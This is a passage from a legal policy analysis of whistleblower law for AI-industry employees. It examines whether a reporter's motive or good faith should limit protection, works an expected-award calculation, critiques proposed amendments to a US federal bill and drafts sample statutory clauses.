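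The Act does not define bad faith. If the term means dishonesty, the condition adds almost nothing, because someone who invents a report does not believe it. If the term includes spite, the condition could work much like the *Street* test. The earlier Act of 2000 withheld protection from people who knew that an allegation was false or "otherwise" acted in bad faith. Under that wording, lying was only one kind of bad faith, so an employer could cite it to argue that the term includes spite. An employee could reply that Parliament meant to encourage reports and that the requirement of reasonable grounds already excludes worthless reports.

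New Zealand's Act is more helpful on subject matter, because serious wrongdoing includes a serious risk to public health or safety. The employee must believe the risk exists now, but need not show that a disaster is more likely than not. This suits AI warnings better than the British rule about future failures. A legislature could therefore copy the Act's list of dangers and leave out the Act's undefined bad-faith condition.

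### Calculation: the expected award under three rules

Suppose an AI evaluator would receive $1,000,000 if she won her case in full. That is realistic for the industry. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year. At that rate, double back pay for a year out of work could exceed $1.1 million if a court included equity.

Her lawyer thinks she has a 50% chance of winning on everything except motive. If she does, there is a 30% chance that the court will find against her on motive.

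- With good faith as a bar, the expected award is 0.5 × 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $350,000.
- With a full 25% reduction for bad faith, it is 0.5 × (0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $750,000) = $462,500.
- With a motive-neutral rule, it is 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000.

The bar therefore costs her $150,000 on average, four times as much as the reduction.

This calculation leaves out legal fees. Suppose her fees are $200,000 and the employer has to pay them only if she wins. Under the motive-neutral rule, she has a 50% chance of paying them herself, which lowers the value of her claim to $400,000. Under the bar, her chance of losing rises to 65%, and the claim is worth $220,000. Arguing about motive would probably also lengthen the hearing and increase the fees.

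The calculation also assumes that evidence of a grudge affects only the finding about motive. But a judge who reads her angry messages may also believe her less about other things, and a motive-neutral statute can't completely remove that risk. If her chance of winning fell from 50% to 45% as a result, the expected award under the motive-neutral rule would fall to $450,000.

Averages can also mislead, because an evaluator with a mortgage may care more about the 65% chance of getting nothing than about an expected award of $350,000.

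Most importantly, the sum includes only the effects on the claimant. It leaves out the value of a warning that prevents a disaster and the harm done by a false accusation. A legislature shouldn't prefer a rule just because it produces larger awards. The sum does show how much a motive test can change the value of a claim when everything else is the same.

### "Good faith" in the 2026 best-practice guide

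In their guide, Ganz and Koch recommend that statutes protect a disclosure regardless of motive. They say that employers often use "mixed-motive arguments" to defeat valid claims, and they want statutes to rule out such arguments explicitly. However, their later list of features of a good internal reporting channel includes a "good faith requirement, as noted in section 1". Section 1 contains the recommendation about motive and a standard of reasonable belief, but no good-faith requirement.

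The guide probably uses "good faith" to mean honest belief. The same part of the guide says that an employee should be able to report to someone she "believes in good faith" can fix the problem, where "in good faith" can only mean "honestly". Several other features of the channel, such as monthly updates, also resemble those in SB 53, where "good faith" probably has the same meaning.

But a company could read "good faith" differently. Suppose its policy says staff "must report in good faith". Ruth reads this a week after losing her promotion and decides that her anger disqualifies her. If she reports anyway, the company's lawyer might argue that she broke the policy. A legislature could prevent both problems by defining good faith as an honest belief that the information is true and adding that motive is irrelevant.

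That definition would leave the same gap as SB 53, because an employee could use the channel honestly and still lose her job if the main protection required reasonable belief. The law should either protect everyone who uses the channel honestly or require companies to warn them that honesty alone will not protect them. Protecting them is the better choice for internal reports, because a mistaken report that stays inside the company does relatively little harm and the company can correct it.

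The phrase "mixed-motive arguments" also needs care because Ganz and Koch appear to mean arguments about the whistleblower's motives, while American employment lawyers also use the term when an employer had several reasons for dismissing someone. A statute that banned mixed-motive arguments without defining the term might seem to stop a company from showing that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. But Ganz and Koch recommend allowing that defence if the employer proves it with clear and convincing evidence.

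The use of "would" rather than "could" in their definition of reasonable belief also has a large effect. They would protect a disclosure if a reasonable person of similar expertise in equivalent circumstances "would believe the same". Under the statute for US federal employees, the test is what a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude. Experts often disagree about what a test score means. If half of them would think a model dangerous and half would not, it is hard to say that a reasonable expert "would" agree with Owen, but a reasonable expert clearly could.

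### Motive and the proposed amendments to the federal bill

In a companion to the guide from the same two groups, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, compare the federal bill with best practice and propose amendments to it. None of the amendments would add the clause about motive that Ganz and Koch recommend in the guide, and the comparison does not mention motive.

The omission is understandable, because the bill already uses a reasonable-belief test and has no motive condition. But a single sentence would remove the risk of another *Fiorillo*. Congress could also add the same sentence to the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Sayidali and colleagues describe as having its own whistleblower protections.

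Several of the proposals would make the sentence more valuable. Gitau and colleagues suggest that if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure, a court should presume that the disclosure was the reason. They take the idea from a Californian law. If Ruth's company dismissed her 60 days after her report, it would have to show another reason. The company might cite the spite behind her report, and the proposed wording does not make clear whether that would count.

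The proposed wording is also circular if read literally. The presumption would apply to "any action prohibited under subsection (a)", but that subsection prohibits a dismissal only if the employer acted because of the disclosure. Ruth would therefore have to prove the employer's reason before the court could presume it. A court would probably avoid a reading that makes the presumption pointless, but Congress could remove the difficulty by changing "prohibited under" to "listed in".

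Gitau and colleagues also want to make it a crime for an individual to retaliate "knowingly and willfully, and with intent to retaliate". The maximum sentence would be one year in prison, or five if the disclosure concerned a substantial and specific danger. A manager might argue that he meant to punish the whistleblower's malice, not the disclosure itself. A clause in the bill stating that a whistleblower's motive is no excuse for punishing her would make this harder to argue. The clause would also be fairer to managers, who would know the rule before they risked prison.

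Other proposals would make protection more valuable, and so might attract people with selfish motives. Gitau and colleagues would count equity in back pay, and they suggest that giving successful claimants their shares early would be a strong incentive to report violations. They would also let a foreign worker who makes a credible showing of retaliation stay and work in the United States for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint is pending. An engineer who expected to lose both her job and her visa would then have a reason to look for something to report.

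An opponent of the bill could fairly raise this concern, but the engineer would still have to reasonably believe what she reported, and the company could rebut the presumption with performance records from before the report. A motive test would also penalise employees for responding to the incentive.

The two documents differ on disclosures to the public. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting them in American law because there is no precedent. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting an employee if official channels have failed, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger, that official channels would be futile, or that using them would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would exclude classified information but set no condition about personal gain. Under their proposal, Helen could be protected when she told a journalist about the unfinished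 tests, despite her shares in the rival, and so could an employee who sold the same story. Congress would have to add a condition if it wanted to exclude the sale.

### Sample clauses

These clauses are for a law that already lists the breaches and dangers it covers, the people it protects and the permitted recipients.

**Belief**

> This Act protects a disclosure if the person making it believed the information tended to show a listed breach or danger, and a disinterested observer with similar expertise could reasonably have reached that belief from the facts the person knew or could readily have found out.

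The drafter avoids "good faith" because courts have given it two meanings. The word "could" allows for reasonable disagreement between experts. The reference to the facts available to the person stops a court from using hindsight. It does not excuse an analyst who heard a joke about deleted logs and never checked the logs.

**Motive**

> A person's motive for making a disclosure does not affect protection or the amount of any remedy. An employer may not rely on that motive as a reason for punishing the person. A court may consider evidence of motive only to decide what the person believed.

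If the statute did not mention motive, a court could add a motive test, as in *Fiorillo*. Without the second sentence, an employer could claim that it had punished the employee's spite rather than the report. Even with that sentence, the employer could still discipline someone for separate conduct, such as threatening a colleague or giving files to a competitor. The last sentence lets a court use a grudge as evidence of lying, which a complete ban on evidence of motive would prevent.

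A legislature that wants a reduction would need to change the first sentence and add this:

> If the employer proves that the person's main purpose was something other than having the matter investigated or put right, the court may reduce the award by up to 25%. The court must disregard any hope of a reward under the law of any country.

This wording defines the bad motive and puts the burden of proof on the employer, neither of which the UK statute does. It also does not penalise a worker for wanting a reward that a government has offered.

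**Internal channels**

> For the purposes of the internal reporting channel, "in good faith" means honestly believing the information to be true. An employer may not punish a person for using the channel in good faith.

The definition removes the ambiguity in Ganz and Koch's guide. The second sentence protects an employee whose belief was honest but not reasonable.

**Personal grievances**

> This Act does not protect information to the extent that it concerns only the person's own treatment or terms of work and has no significant implications for anyone else. This exclusion does not apply to a complaint of retaliation under this Act.

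The phrase "to the extent that" allows a court to separate Ruth's promotion from the virus test instead of treating her whole email as a private quarrel. The phrase "anyone else" means that a danger isn't measured only by its effect on the company. The exception for retaliation matters because a whistleblower who complains that the company has punished her is often complaining about her own treatment.

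**Knowing falsehood**

> This Act does not protect a person for giving information that the person knew to be false. Anyone who alleges such knowledge must prove it.

This clause does not cover a report that merely turns out to be wrong, or one that nobody can confirm. It also removes protection only from the false information. If Owen accurately reported the 31 correct answers but lied by saying that the evaluators had marked the whole test, the company could punish him for the lie but not for reporting the accurate figures.

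**Payment for public disclosures**

> This Act does not protect a disclosure to the public if the person agreed beforehand to receive payment for it. A reward under the law of any country does not count as payment.

A law needs this clause only if it protects public disclosures. The clause lets a court look for an agreement instead of speculating about whether an employee hoped an article would help her career. Its reference to any country would also have settled whether a British worker can hope for an American reward without losing her protection.
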